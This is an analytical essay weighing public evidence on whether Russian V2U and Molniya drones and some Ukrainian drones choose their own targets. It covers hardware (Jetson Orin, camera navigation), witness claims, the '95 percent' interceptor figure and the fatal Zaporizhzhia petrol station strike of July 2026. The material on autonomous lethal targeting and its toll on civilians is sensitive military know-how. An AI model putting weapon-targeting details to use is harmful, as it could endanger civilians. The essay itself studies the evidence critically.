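The V2Us that HUR described in June 2025 had a piloted mode. They carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a Russian operator could steer by video over Ukraine's mobile network. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* points out that they had only one satellite navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. HUR thought the drone navigated instead by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain. A downward-facing laser rangefinder may have helped by measuring the shape of the land.

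The photographs were on a 128-gigabyte drive. The size of a drive does not show what is on it, but such a large one is better evidence of navigation by camera than of target selection. A trained recognition program of the kind reported in the V2U takes up at most a few hundred megabytes, whereas detailed pictures of a large area can easily fill the rest. Some accounts treated the drive as a sign of self-targeting, and UNITED24 Media's *New Russian attack drone hunts targets without GPS or human control* suggested that more than 100 gigabytes of visual information could let the drone classify and select targets.

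That same month, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine learning generally still needed some communication with an operator. The V2Us that HUR held were consistent with this because they had the means to communicate.

V2Us then began to appear without a modem. In September 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash who had inspected captured V2Us, reported at least three. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* shows his photograph of the empty space under the cover where the modem used to be. Kateryna Bondar, who had found no autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield a year earlier, made the missing modem central to her April 2026 CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. She wrote that V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other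 external communication system, and concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

On 26 February 2026, Beskrestnov reported a V2U with a new Chinese mesh modem, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones*. In a mesh network, each drone relays signals for the others, which extends the range.

| Period | Radio equipment reported in V2Us | Could an operator steer them? |
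|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Mobile network modem | Yes, where there was coverage |
| September 2025 | None in at least three drones | No |
| October and November 2025 | None in the intercepted drones that Bondar describes | No |
| February 2026 | Mesh modem in at least one drone | Probably, within reach of the network |

No pilot could have steered the drones without modems or marked a target for them on a screen during the flight. But someone could still have chosen the target before launch. A drone that navigates by camera can fly to a stored position and dive there, as a cruise missile does, and its wreck would contain much the same parts as that of a drone that selects its own target. The target it hit would be better evidence than the wreck. If a V2U without a modem struck a truck that had been moving since launch, stored coordinates could hardly explain the hit. Neither Beskrestnov's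 September report nor Bondar's case study ties one of these drones to such an attack.

The return of a radio link complicates Bondar's account of a steady move towards full autonomy. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* describes mesh networks as a way to control drones in real time. But a modem could also send back images for training the software, or let drones in a group exchange information, so its return does not prove that pilots had taken over again. Russia may also have been flying several versions at once. In mid-May 2025 Beskrestnov estimated that it was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month, so a handful of recovered drones cannot show what share had a radio link.

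### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The main evidence that V2Us chose targets in combat is an attack that Beskrestnov reported on 24 May 2025. Seven drones flew to Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, formed a circle and then dived. He thought they had detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, and decided to attack them. Bondar adds that the drones deviated from a planned mission when they detected the vehicles and civilians. She treats this as evidence that the drones selected targets individually and made decisions as a group.

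An investigator needs the planned route to know that a drone has left it, and Bondar does not cite a mission file or a log. Two other explanations fit what people on the ground could have seen. Planners might have given all seven drones the same position in the village and told them to circle there until the group was complete. Or operators might have watched the video and picked the targets themselves. V2Us still carried modems in June and July, so the seven used in this May attack very probably had them too.

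The strongest evidence about the V2U's behaviour therefore comes from drones that a person could probably have steered. Its hardware is best documented in later drones, whose targets nobody has described. Combining evidence from the two groups makes it look more certain that the V2U chooses its own targets than the evidence from either group does alone.

Bondar's V2U case study relies mainly on HUR's data, Beskrestnov's posts, videos and press articles, many of which repeat those two sources. She states that she did not examine the drone's components in depth. Her research as a whole drew on a wider range of sources, all of them open: Russian policy documents, official statements and media reports, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels (some of them closed or semi-closed), and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Foreign specialists on the Russian armed forces helped check her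 technical interpretations. The Telegram channels were probably more useful for her studies of drones whose Russian makers are known.

She writes that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used free program that finds objects in pictures, but also that it recognises things by "contrast, shape, and motion rather than semantic classification". The two claims do not fit together well, because YOLOv5 examines one picture at a time and gives each object a class label. Either kind of software could support self-targeting. A drone that dives at whatever stands out and moves is selecting a target, but it would be much worse at avoiding buses than one that had learned to tell them from tanks.

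The purpose of the coloured wings is also uncertain. Beskrestnov believed that the paint helped the drones recognise one another. Bondar describes groups of six or seven flying at staggered heights, keeping each other in view and regrouping after a loss, but she calls the visual explanation "inferential". Colours would also help a ground crew tell apart drones with different settings. Finding painted wings in the recognition program's class list would be good evidence for her account. Long War Journal suggested that the drones might communicate by radio instead, which was possible in May but would not have worked for the versions without a modem.

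Evidence that V2Us harmed civilians is thinner than later summaries suggest. Bondar's executive summary refers to "resulting civilian casualties", but her case study names no victims and gives no number. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, published about two weeks after the May incident, called it an "attempted strike". In September Beskrestnov said that a drone had attacked a crowd at a market. The OECD's incident database summarised news reports of his comments in an AI-generated entry, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025). The entry lists death and injury as harms but does not identify anyone who was harmed.

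A later attack in the same village could add to the confusion. On 22 July 2025, a Russian drone strike set fire to a market in Velykyi Burluk and injured a woman, as Balachuk (2025) reported in *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones*. The emergency service's statement refers only to a drone strike, so the injury cannot be attributed to a V2U. When three people died in Zaporizhzhia a year later, Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. This is consistent with her earlier reference to casualties if those people were wounded rather than killed, but the April report documents no wounded either.

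Long War Journal gave two possible explanations for the May attack if the drones selected civilian vehicles by themselves. The drones may have mistaken them for military vehicles, or their developers may have programmed them to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides often travel in them. A class list with the single entry "car" would fit both explanations.

### What a powerful processor can show

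The V2U's Nvidia Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. In November 2026, the Ukrainian investigators Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology publication AIN compared it with older and cheaper hardware. Their *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") shows how little computing power some kinds of autonomy need.

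| Hardware | Computing power | Where it appears | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit that processes pictures from the Otblesk-U optical system | Intel i386 processor at about 25 MHz, 32 MB of flash memory, unit weight about 20 kg | Kh-101 cruise missile | Match the ground below with stored pictures |
| Credit-card-sized computer similar to a Raspberry Pi 4, as in the Susanin module | 1.5 to 1.8 GHz, 4 to 8 GB of memory | Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones | Navigate by camera; comparable boards can also follow a target that an operator has chosen |
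| Nvidia Jetson Orin | Graphics processor that makes many calculations at once | V2U and some Shahed-136 drones | Also detect and classify objects quickly |

The small computers run at 60 to 72 times the clock speed of the Kh-101's processor, and the difference in computing power is even larger because modern processors do more in each cycle. Yet the Kh-101's processor could guide a missile without satellite navigation, so a camera on a drone does not imply that its processor can recognise trucks.

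A Jetson makes recognition much easier, but its presence in a drone does not show what the builders wanted it for. The same chip can match terrain, follow a marked vehicle or label a tank, because all three involve large numbers of similar calculations on images. Even with a recognition program installed, an operator might still choose every target.

A Jetson board can still be evidence that a drone selects its own targets. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 new drones select their own targets and 18 of those 20 carry a Jetson, while 24 of the other 80 carry one for navigation or to help a pilot. Of the 42 drones with a Jetson, 18 would select their own targets, so finding the board would raise the probability from 20 percent to about 43 percent. The size of the increase depends on how often designers put a Jetson in drones that do not select targets, which nobody outside Russia's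 drone industry knows well.

Jetson modules have been found in drones other than the V2U. Bondar lists an older Jetson in the ZALA 421-16E, a reconnaissance drone. UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera* reports that HUR found a Jetson Orin in a Shahed-136. Shaheds have usually attacked fixed positions. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, an Nvidia spokesperson described the modules as consumer products for students, developers and startups.

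Captured hardware is better evidence that a drone lacks a capability than that it has one. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI features for its large Orion drone, but Ukrainian examinations of wrecks found none of the advanced onboard computing that such features usually need. Bondar concluded from this and Orion's combat record that it was a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automatic assistance. This reasoning applies only to targeting by camera, because matching radio signals, as the Harpy does, takes far less computing.

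Bondar's most quoted figure is the 705 "AI-relevant" components she counted in Russian drones. She selected 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors from the unmanned aircraft parts in HUR's database as of January 2026. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. China accounted for less than 9 percent of the total, although restricted electronics reach Russia mainly through China.

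These figures are useful for studying supply chains but are weak evidence of autonomy. Bondar included every processor that could theoretically support AI, and the sensors she counted include accelerometers and gyroscopes, which any drone needs to fly level. More than a fifth of the processors came from Swiss companies, which probably reflects small control chips from Swiss-based STMicroelectronics rather than powerful image processors. The figures also count components, not attacks, so they cannot be converted into *h*, the share of attacks with hardware capable of self-targeting. A single drone can contribute many parts, and the database does not show how many drones of each type Russia flew. Bondar warned that the components do not by themselves confirm autonomy in operation.

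On 12 August 2026, HUR announced that it had identified the same board, a Jetson Orin, in a much larger weapon, the new S-71M Monokhrom air-launched cruise missile (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). According to The Insider, the module's markings show it was made in March 2025. HUR wrote only that the module "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence, and a parts list can't establish much more than that. The missile might use the module to find and classify targets, or for a modern version of the Kh-101's scene matching.

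UNN's *Russia is developing not just the S-71 cruise missile* had already described the S-71M as a weapon in development that would search for targets and decide on attacks using a target database. The Jetson fits that description and makes it somewhat more plausible. But the description concerns what developers intended, and HUR's announcement did not include a class list or attack rules from the missile's memory.

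The passive radar seeker in HUR's announcement, a device that detects the signals of enemy radars, may deserve more attention than the Jetson. Reports mention 35 newly published components, some of them from the seeker. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) places all 35 in the missile, while Levytska attributes them to samples of Russian weaponry in general. Both connect the seeker with Geran-2 drones, and ArmyInform says Russia had begun fitting it to them to find and strike air defences. A drone that searches an area and dives at any matching radar is self-targeting, like a Harpy, even without a Jetson. If planners send it towards one radar that they have already located, the seeker provides terminal guidance.

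Molfar and AIN argue that current Russian systems are one step from full self-targeting, which existing hardware and software already allow. They also argue that Russia has a motive, because without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays, it can attack distant targets only at known coordinates. A self-targeting weapon could hunt moving vehicles far behind the front. They add that an attacker with enough cheap weapons could tolerate an error rate of 25 percent. If that means choosing the wrong object in a quarter of attacks, civilians could suffer much of the harm. This is a good argument that Russia would want such weapons, but it is not evidence of how often it uses them.

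### "Likely" in April, "no one" in July

Three months after the April report, Bondar and a colleague wrote for CSIS that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the weapon itself. This is not a clear retraction, because the next sentence calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and says that Russia has come closest, and a later passage says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The piece reports no new finding about the V2U that would explain a change of mind.

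The statements are consistent if "fully autonomous" and "end-to-end" autonomy mean different things. The July article describes end-to-end autonomy as giving a machine a goal and letting it plan its route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. This resembles the demanding standard in the earlier CSIS study of Ukraine. The July article also quotes the Pentagon's much lower threshold, which requires only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself.

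Beskrestnov seems to use a third meaning of "autonomous". He called the V2U fully autonomous when he found it had no communication channel, although he also believed it chose its own targets. Comparing the V2U with other weapons makes the differences between these meanings easier to see.

| Meaning of "fully autonomous" | Cruise missile with stored coordinates and no radio link | Original Harpy | V2U without a modem |
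|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can steer it after launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It selects and attacks targets by itself | No | Yes | Reportedly |
| It receives a goal and works out the route, target and method | No | No | Not shown |

Russia's V2U could count as a fielded autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition even if nobody has fielded a weapon that meets the July standard. The April report allows for this reading, since its introduction says that Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy. The April verdict is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the Pentagon's threshold is low and the Harpy met it more than three decades earlier. The V2U would differ from the Harpy by picking out vehicles or people in camera images.

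The definitions remove the contradiction, but the evidence in the table's middle row is still missing. It is reasonable to say the V2U can "likely" select targets, given HUR's direct access to the drones, the suitable computer and the versions without a control link. "Likely" is too strong for the attack on Velykyi Burluk, where it remains plausible that the drones used pilots or stored coordinates. If HUR's specialists have read the class list and attack rules on a V2U's drive, publishing them would show whether the drone needs a person to choose its target. Matching a flight log to a known strike could show whether a person chose the target in that case.

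## Ukrainian accounts of self-targeting drones, disclosed in mid-2026

In mid-2026, two prominent Ukrainians told journalists that their side had already used drones that chose their own targets, but neither account came with a wreck, a log or a recording. For the Russian V2U, by contrast, outsiders have wrecks but no testimony from the people who programmed it.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

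The first account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke to a reporter at a London press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. New Scientist published it on 10 June in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He described a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the Ukrainian military sent out ten quadcopters programmed to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them.

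In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy explains that the drones had no connection and sent back no video, so nobody could watch the attack. He also says that "Everything it sees will be killed". Pilots later flew other drones over the area to inspect it, and the result he reported, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", came from that inspection.

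If the account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under both the ICRC's definition and the Pentagon's, because people chose an area, nobody could intervene after launch, and software decided what to hit. The share *m* of self-targeting attacks would then be above zero, but very small, since the account covers ten drones in a war that uses up millions.

It is less clear how much Kokhanovskyy saw himself. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* ("Ukraine tested fully autonomous killer drones two years ago") reports that his present company took no part in the test, but that he claimed to have first-hand information about it. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as "his aircraft". He could explain what the software was set to attack if he had worked on it, but he might know only the result if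 he had heard about the test from its crew. Even someone at the launch site could not have seen the drones choose their targets.

The later inspection cannot fill this gap. It found dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but artillery, mines or piloted drones on the same stretch of front could have hit them. A picture of the area from just before the launch would have helped, as would drone fragments beside the truck. If the truck was parked, a drone flying to stored coordinates could also have destroyed it, though the deaths of soldiers on foot are harder to explain that way.

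The result also doesn't fit well with the claim that everything in the area would be dead. If one drone hit each soldier and another hit the truck, seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They may have found nothing, crashed, or dived at bushes. Without video, nobody can tell how often the software mistook something harmless for a target, which is the main thing an army would want to learn from such a test.

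Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also places the test both "about two years ago" and during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which are hard to reconcile. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer and autumn of 2023, nearly three years before the interview. In mid-2024, about two years before it, the Russians were the ones attacking at Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have been vague about the year or meant a smaller counterattack, or the outlet may have added the counteroffensive itself.

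The technology fits 2024 slightly better, since the Institute for the Study of War dates a Ukrainian demonstration of machine-vision drones to March of that year. But the developers of the Saker Scout had claimed autonomous strikes in 2023, so that year is possible too. Comparing the account with records of Russian losses would require knowing which year to search.

### How one account became a confirmation

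New Scientist's headline presented the deaths as fact, although the claim rested on one man's account to the magazine. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* went further by adding "confirmed" to its headline, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) called the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) used both "confirmed" and "If true" within a few sentences. It also changed "a couple" of soldiers to two, and dev.ua changed it to several.

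Kokhanovskyy was the source of this claim, so he could not also confirm it. The later articles add no second witness, so together they are no stronger as evidence than the first. Some writers were more careful, as some were with the UN report on Libya. The dev.ua article put a question mark in its headline and "allegedly" in its text, and craigssmith wrote "If accurate" in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* still described Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence that drones had killed soldiers in this way.

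Most of the experts journalists consulted discussed what the test would mean if it had happened. One academic told New Scientist that the news was horrendous and that such weapons rob people of their dignity. Another inferred that the test had shown armies do better with humans in the loop, presumably because nobody had repeated it. Kokhanovskyy says government restrictions stopped the project. Both explanations may be right, and the seven missing drones give some support to the second academic's guess.

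Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert and flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" was software that takes over when a drone loses its connection. In Kokhanovskyy's version, the drones instead switched modes after a planned flight. The difference matters for estimating *m* because, if Svitan is right and many drones carry the software, every successful jamming attempt could turn a piloted drone into a self-targeting one. But the outlet also reports that such technology is not yet in wide use, and it is unclear whether Svitan knew anything about this test.

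Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, noted in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that a drone without a data link may leave no operator log or video, so its attacks are harder to verify and easier to deny.

### What Ukraine's rules prohibit

Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thought it unlikely to do so. Ukrainian officials have said publicly that humans will decide on the use of lethal force, as *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) noted in March 2026, when the defence ministry opened its combat videos to companies for training AI models. In April, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, spoke in Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026) of automating only parts of the sequence from finding a target to destroying it.

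Accounts of the actual rule differ, and the differences are large enough to change which drones it would allow.

| Account | Reported rule | Can software steer a drone onto a truck that a pilot has chosen? | Can a drone choose an empty truck by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | No fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage | Yes | Yes |
| UNITED24 Media | No fully autonomous operation; humans must verify targets in the final stages | Only if the pilot can still check the target | No |
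| Mako | No AI in the final stage of interception | No | No |

Mako's version cannot be literally right, because it would prohibit last-mile guidance, which Ukrainian units use openly. UNITED24 Media's version would be hard to reconcile with the use of the same drones whenever jamming cut the video before the pilot could verify the target. The narrow version fits Ukrainian practice best.

The rule's legal force is also uncertain. UNITED24 Media describes it as a defence ministry rule but also writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons, and Bondar had earlier told GZERO Media much the same. These statements are compatible if the ministry has given units and suppliers an unpublished internal instruction. Some restriction probably exists, since officials at the London event said that the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax it. But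 outsiders cannot check compliance without seeing the rule's text, and its being in force in 2026 does not show what was allowed in 2024.

### Fedorov and the strikes in Crimea

The second account came from a much more senior source, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed in July 2026 after six months as Ukraine's defence minister. In an interview later that month, reported in the New York Times article *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Fedorov mentioned a drone that chooses targets autonomously with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

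The statement describes self-targeting more directly than most official remarks do, but Fedorov gave no date, number of strikes, type of target or result. The article paraphrases him, so the key word "chooses" may be the reporter's. Planners may also have picked a particular target before launch and left the drone only to find it, as with X-Drone's long-range software. An official might loosely describe that as choosing.

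Fedorov had used similar language before. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel, as digital minister he announced a large drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres, after which the small drones "autonomously find and attack targets" such as aircraft and air defence systems. Nothing published links this weapon to the strikes he mentioned in July, although Crimea would be a natural place to use it.

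Strikes on parked aircraft or radars would also fit the narrow version of Ukraine's rule, which protects only people from fully autonomous targeting. Under the broader versions, the tests Fedorov described would have needed an exception.

He was open about his interest in the drone, which he mentioned while listing technologies he might work on if he moved to a private company, along with lasers, cheap missiles and humanoid combat robots. About a month later, he announced his own defence company, with Alex Karp, the head of the American software company Palantir, as its first major investor (Murdoch, 2026, *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*). In late September he announced an "Army of Robots" initiative, and one of its aims was for a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov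 announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). The accompanying AI-generated video described a war fought by robots and added, "we are already there". Farrell pointed out that the ground robots then in use almost always had a human driver.

### How far to believe interested witnesses

Both men stood to gain if people believed them. Kokhanovskyy wanted Ukraine to change its rules and, according to Small Wars Journal, was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needed a human only at the last step. An interest of this kind does not make a statement false, but it does make the statement less informative, because the witness might have said the same thing anyway. The usual way to express this is

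odds after hearing the statement = odds before × *P*(statement if true) / *P*(statement if false).

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone maker would be 60 percent likely to tell such a story if the test had happened as described, and 30 percent likely if it had been less impressive or had never happened. Hearing the story should then double the odds that the test happened as described, so a reader who thought this 50 percent likely should now think it about 67 percent likely. If the maker were equally likely to tell the story in both cases, hearing it should not change the reader's estimate.

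Fedorov's statement should probably get a higher ratio. A defence minister would see the results of secret tests, and many officers and officials, including some who had quarrelled with him, would know if he had invented them. The admission also contradicted the government's public line, but by late July he was no longer minister and did not have to defend it. A successful test reflected well on the robot warfare he had promoted, so the admission was only partly against his interest.

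The second half of his statement, that the drone was "not mass produced", is hard to assess. It is believable from a minister boasting about his record, who would have preferred to say that the drone was in mass production. But someone about to raise money would benefit from describing a weapon that has worked in combat and still needs a factory. The rest of the interview supports the claim, because Fedorov described autonomous systems attacking targets as a "next stage" after remote piloting. Kokhanovskyy, too, described a single test that led nowhere. A salesman has little reason to make his technology sound rarer than it is, so the agreement between Fedorov and Kokhanovskyy that such attacks were exceptional is more reliable than the details of either story.

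The two accounts concern different events, so neither corroborates the other, but both are evidence about whether Ukraine had ever used a self-targeting drone in combat. If the first had a 60 percent chance of being right and the second 75 percent, and any errors were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 90 percent. The true figure should be lower, because the two men shared a cause and an industry, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. It still seems more likely than not that Ukraine had tried such drones in combat by mid-2026. The claim that they killed people is weaker, because Kokhanovskyy is its only source.

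The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, went beyond this evidence in August. Its *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) called the requirement for human approval of every lethal attack "effectively dead" because of the war in Ukraine. One reported test and one weapon that nobody had mass-produced do not show that Ukrainian forces had stopped approving attacks. The paper's proposal, that commanders should answer for the software they select and the area they mark on a map, would suit Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters well.

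### What "95 percent" counts

A third Ukrainian claim from the same months came from Brave1, the government's programme for defence start-ups. On 22 May 2026 it reported that an interceptor drone had automated 95 percent of the process of shooting down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. By 10 June the figure had changed to "up to 95%" of operations in ArmyInform's *Ukrainian-made interceptor drones are already autonomously take down Shahed-type UAVs* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* names MaXon Systems as the developer.

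The remaining human step was choosing the target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Next-generation interceptors*, said that an operator follows the targets in real time, selects one and orders the attack. The system then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and hits it. Fedorov, who was still minister, described the operator's part as "one click" in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). UNITED24 Media adds that the operator can cancel at any moment. The interceptor therefore had a human in the loop. The headline of Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* said that drones were killing Shaheds "on autopilot", but the article correctly described an operator selecting the target and authorising the attack.

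None of these announcements explains what the 95 percent is a percentage of. The ministry wrote that the figure covers the cycle from launch to destruction, but it also wrote that the operator selects the target before the interceptor sets off. Different ways of counting give different results for the same drone, as some hypothetical cases show.

| What is counted | Assumption | Automated share |
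|---|---|---|
| Functions | Software performs all six except target selection | 83% |
| Time | The operator needs 15 seconds in an engagement of 5 minutes | 95% |
| Time | The operator needs 15 seconds in an engagement of 10 minutes | 97.5% |
| Required steps after launch | The operator has already chosen the target | 100% |

If autonomy is measured by time, the interceptor scores higher when the Shahed is further away, even though the operator does the same thing. Removing the operator's click would raise the score only from 95 to 100 percent, but it would turn a guided weapon into a self-targeting one. The percentage is still a reasonable measure of how much work the system saves its crew, which is what matters when dozens of Shaheds arrive at once and trained pilots are scarce.

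The number is also easy to confuse with others that don't measure who selects a target. Euromaidan Press reports in the same article that Ukraine intercepts 95 percent of Shaheds. Fedorov told Kramer that drones cause about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's August article gives success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptors.

A mass attack could still make the operator's role less clear. Suppose an operator clicks on one Shahed in a group of five, and three of them are in the interceptor camera's view when it arrives. If the software locks onto the nearest, it may hit a drone the operator didn't select, much like the munition fired at a column of tanks. That would hardly matter if all three were Shaheds, but one could be a Ukrainian interceptor. According to razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself*, the trials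 documented only single targets, and nobody had publicly confirmed how the system behaves when dozens arrive together.

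## The Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had chosen the station and that the drone's onboard software had chosen what to hit inside it. The public evidence is better than for any earlier report of self-targeting in the war, because it combines a known attack with electronics that specialists recovered and read. Most of it became public in a New York Times investigation in late August.

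The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone made of plywood and other simple parts. A pilot normally steers it by radio, but the ones that alarmed Ukrainian specialists that summer had no radio.

### Warnings and a first interception

Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had inspected captured V2Us, was by then advising Ukraine's defence minister. According to InternetUA (2026), he wrote on Facebook on 1 July that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna, had attacked a Ukrainian site. He had seen the same setup in the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train its software, and he called seeing it in a Molniya a bad sign.

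Two days later, DSnews (2026) reported his warning that Russia had begun using the new variant on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. He also said that drone detectors no longer helped. These detectors pick up radio signals, so they miss a drone that transmits nothing.

Ukrainian crews had already shot down some of these drones. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) dates the first interceptions to late June and credits police, National Guard and anti-aircraft units using interceptor drones from the Ukrainian manufacturer General Cherry. Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration (not Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister), announced the interceptions. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* calls this the first confirmed interception of the variant. According to preliminary Ukrainian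 assessments, its main operator was Russia's 50th Varyag brigade, alongside Rubicon, another unit that tests new drones.

The crews had to destroy these drones physically because there was no radio link to jam, but that does not show how the drones got their targets. According to Beskrestnov, Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which would be just as hard to jam even though a pilot would have full control of it.

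Beskrestnov described the drones more fully on 7 July, the day after the fatal strike, in an interview summarised in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). They had no satellite navigation. They compared the camera picture with stored images to follow a route to a designated point, then found "the target they need" and could attack it. He said the recognition program was usually YOLOv5, which others had reported in the V2U. Russia had spent several years trying to train a neural network, and he thought it had succeeded.

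His account of the missing equipment is based on inspection, but his account of target selection seems to be based partly on the new system's resemblance to the V2U's. The evidence that the V2U selected its own targets was incomplete, so the resemblance could not establish whether the Molniya did. The unencrypted modules described in August were potentially much stronger evidence.

### The attack

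At 09:57 on 6 July, 24 Kanal (2026) reported that a drone had hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and wounded three people. By 17:23 the emergency service had counted one woman dead and at least ten people injured, according to KP.UA (2026). That evening the toll was two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. One of the injured had probably died in the meantime, since the last two counts both add up to eleven.

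It is unclear whether the first report describes the same strike. According to Holovne v Ukraini (2026), the emergency service said the fatal attack happened in the morning, but two drones may have hit petrol stations that day. The exact time would matter to anyone trying to match the explosion with a flight log or a recording of radio traffic.

Nothing in these first reports suggested that the drone used artificial intelligence. Ivan Fedorov wrote that an attack drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars there, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). In a more specific account that emerged seven weeks later, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators had sent the drone to the station, where software was to pick the final aim point, but the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck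 a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The two accounts are compatible if the building stands close to the forecourt, or if another drone from the same group damaged the station.

The strike killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The first reports gave Bubynets's age as 18. Karpii was not in the death count on the evening of the attack, so he probably died later.

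The claim that the drone was targeting propane tanks depends entirely on what specialists found in the software, because the drone collided with the wall. If it had dived into a propane tank at the edge of the forecourt, the point of impact would have suggested what it was aiming at.

### What investigators found, and in which drone

Ukrainian specialists examined several Molniyas. Some had exploded, while others had failed to detonate and were largely intact. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile news outlet's summary of the investigation, lists what they found.

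None of the drones had an antenna for communicating with an operator, though all carried cameras. The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. Together, the missing antennas and the lack of signals make it very unlikely that a pilot marked a target by radio during the approach. An antenna can break off in a crash, but that would not explain why the whole group was silent in flight.

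The computers were Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, the same general-purpose boards found earlier in the V2U and other Russian weapons. Specialists found that the memory held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. As with the V2U, such pictures are evidence that the drone navigated by camera, but they do not show who or what chose the target.

Only the code is direct evidence about target selection. Specialists reported that they could read it and that it showed which kinds of object, such as propane tanks, the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. A program that only recognises objects could be there to highlight them for a pilot, but if a drone has no pilot, a list of objects to attack is much harder to explain unless the drone was meant to choose among them.

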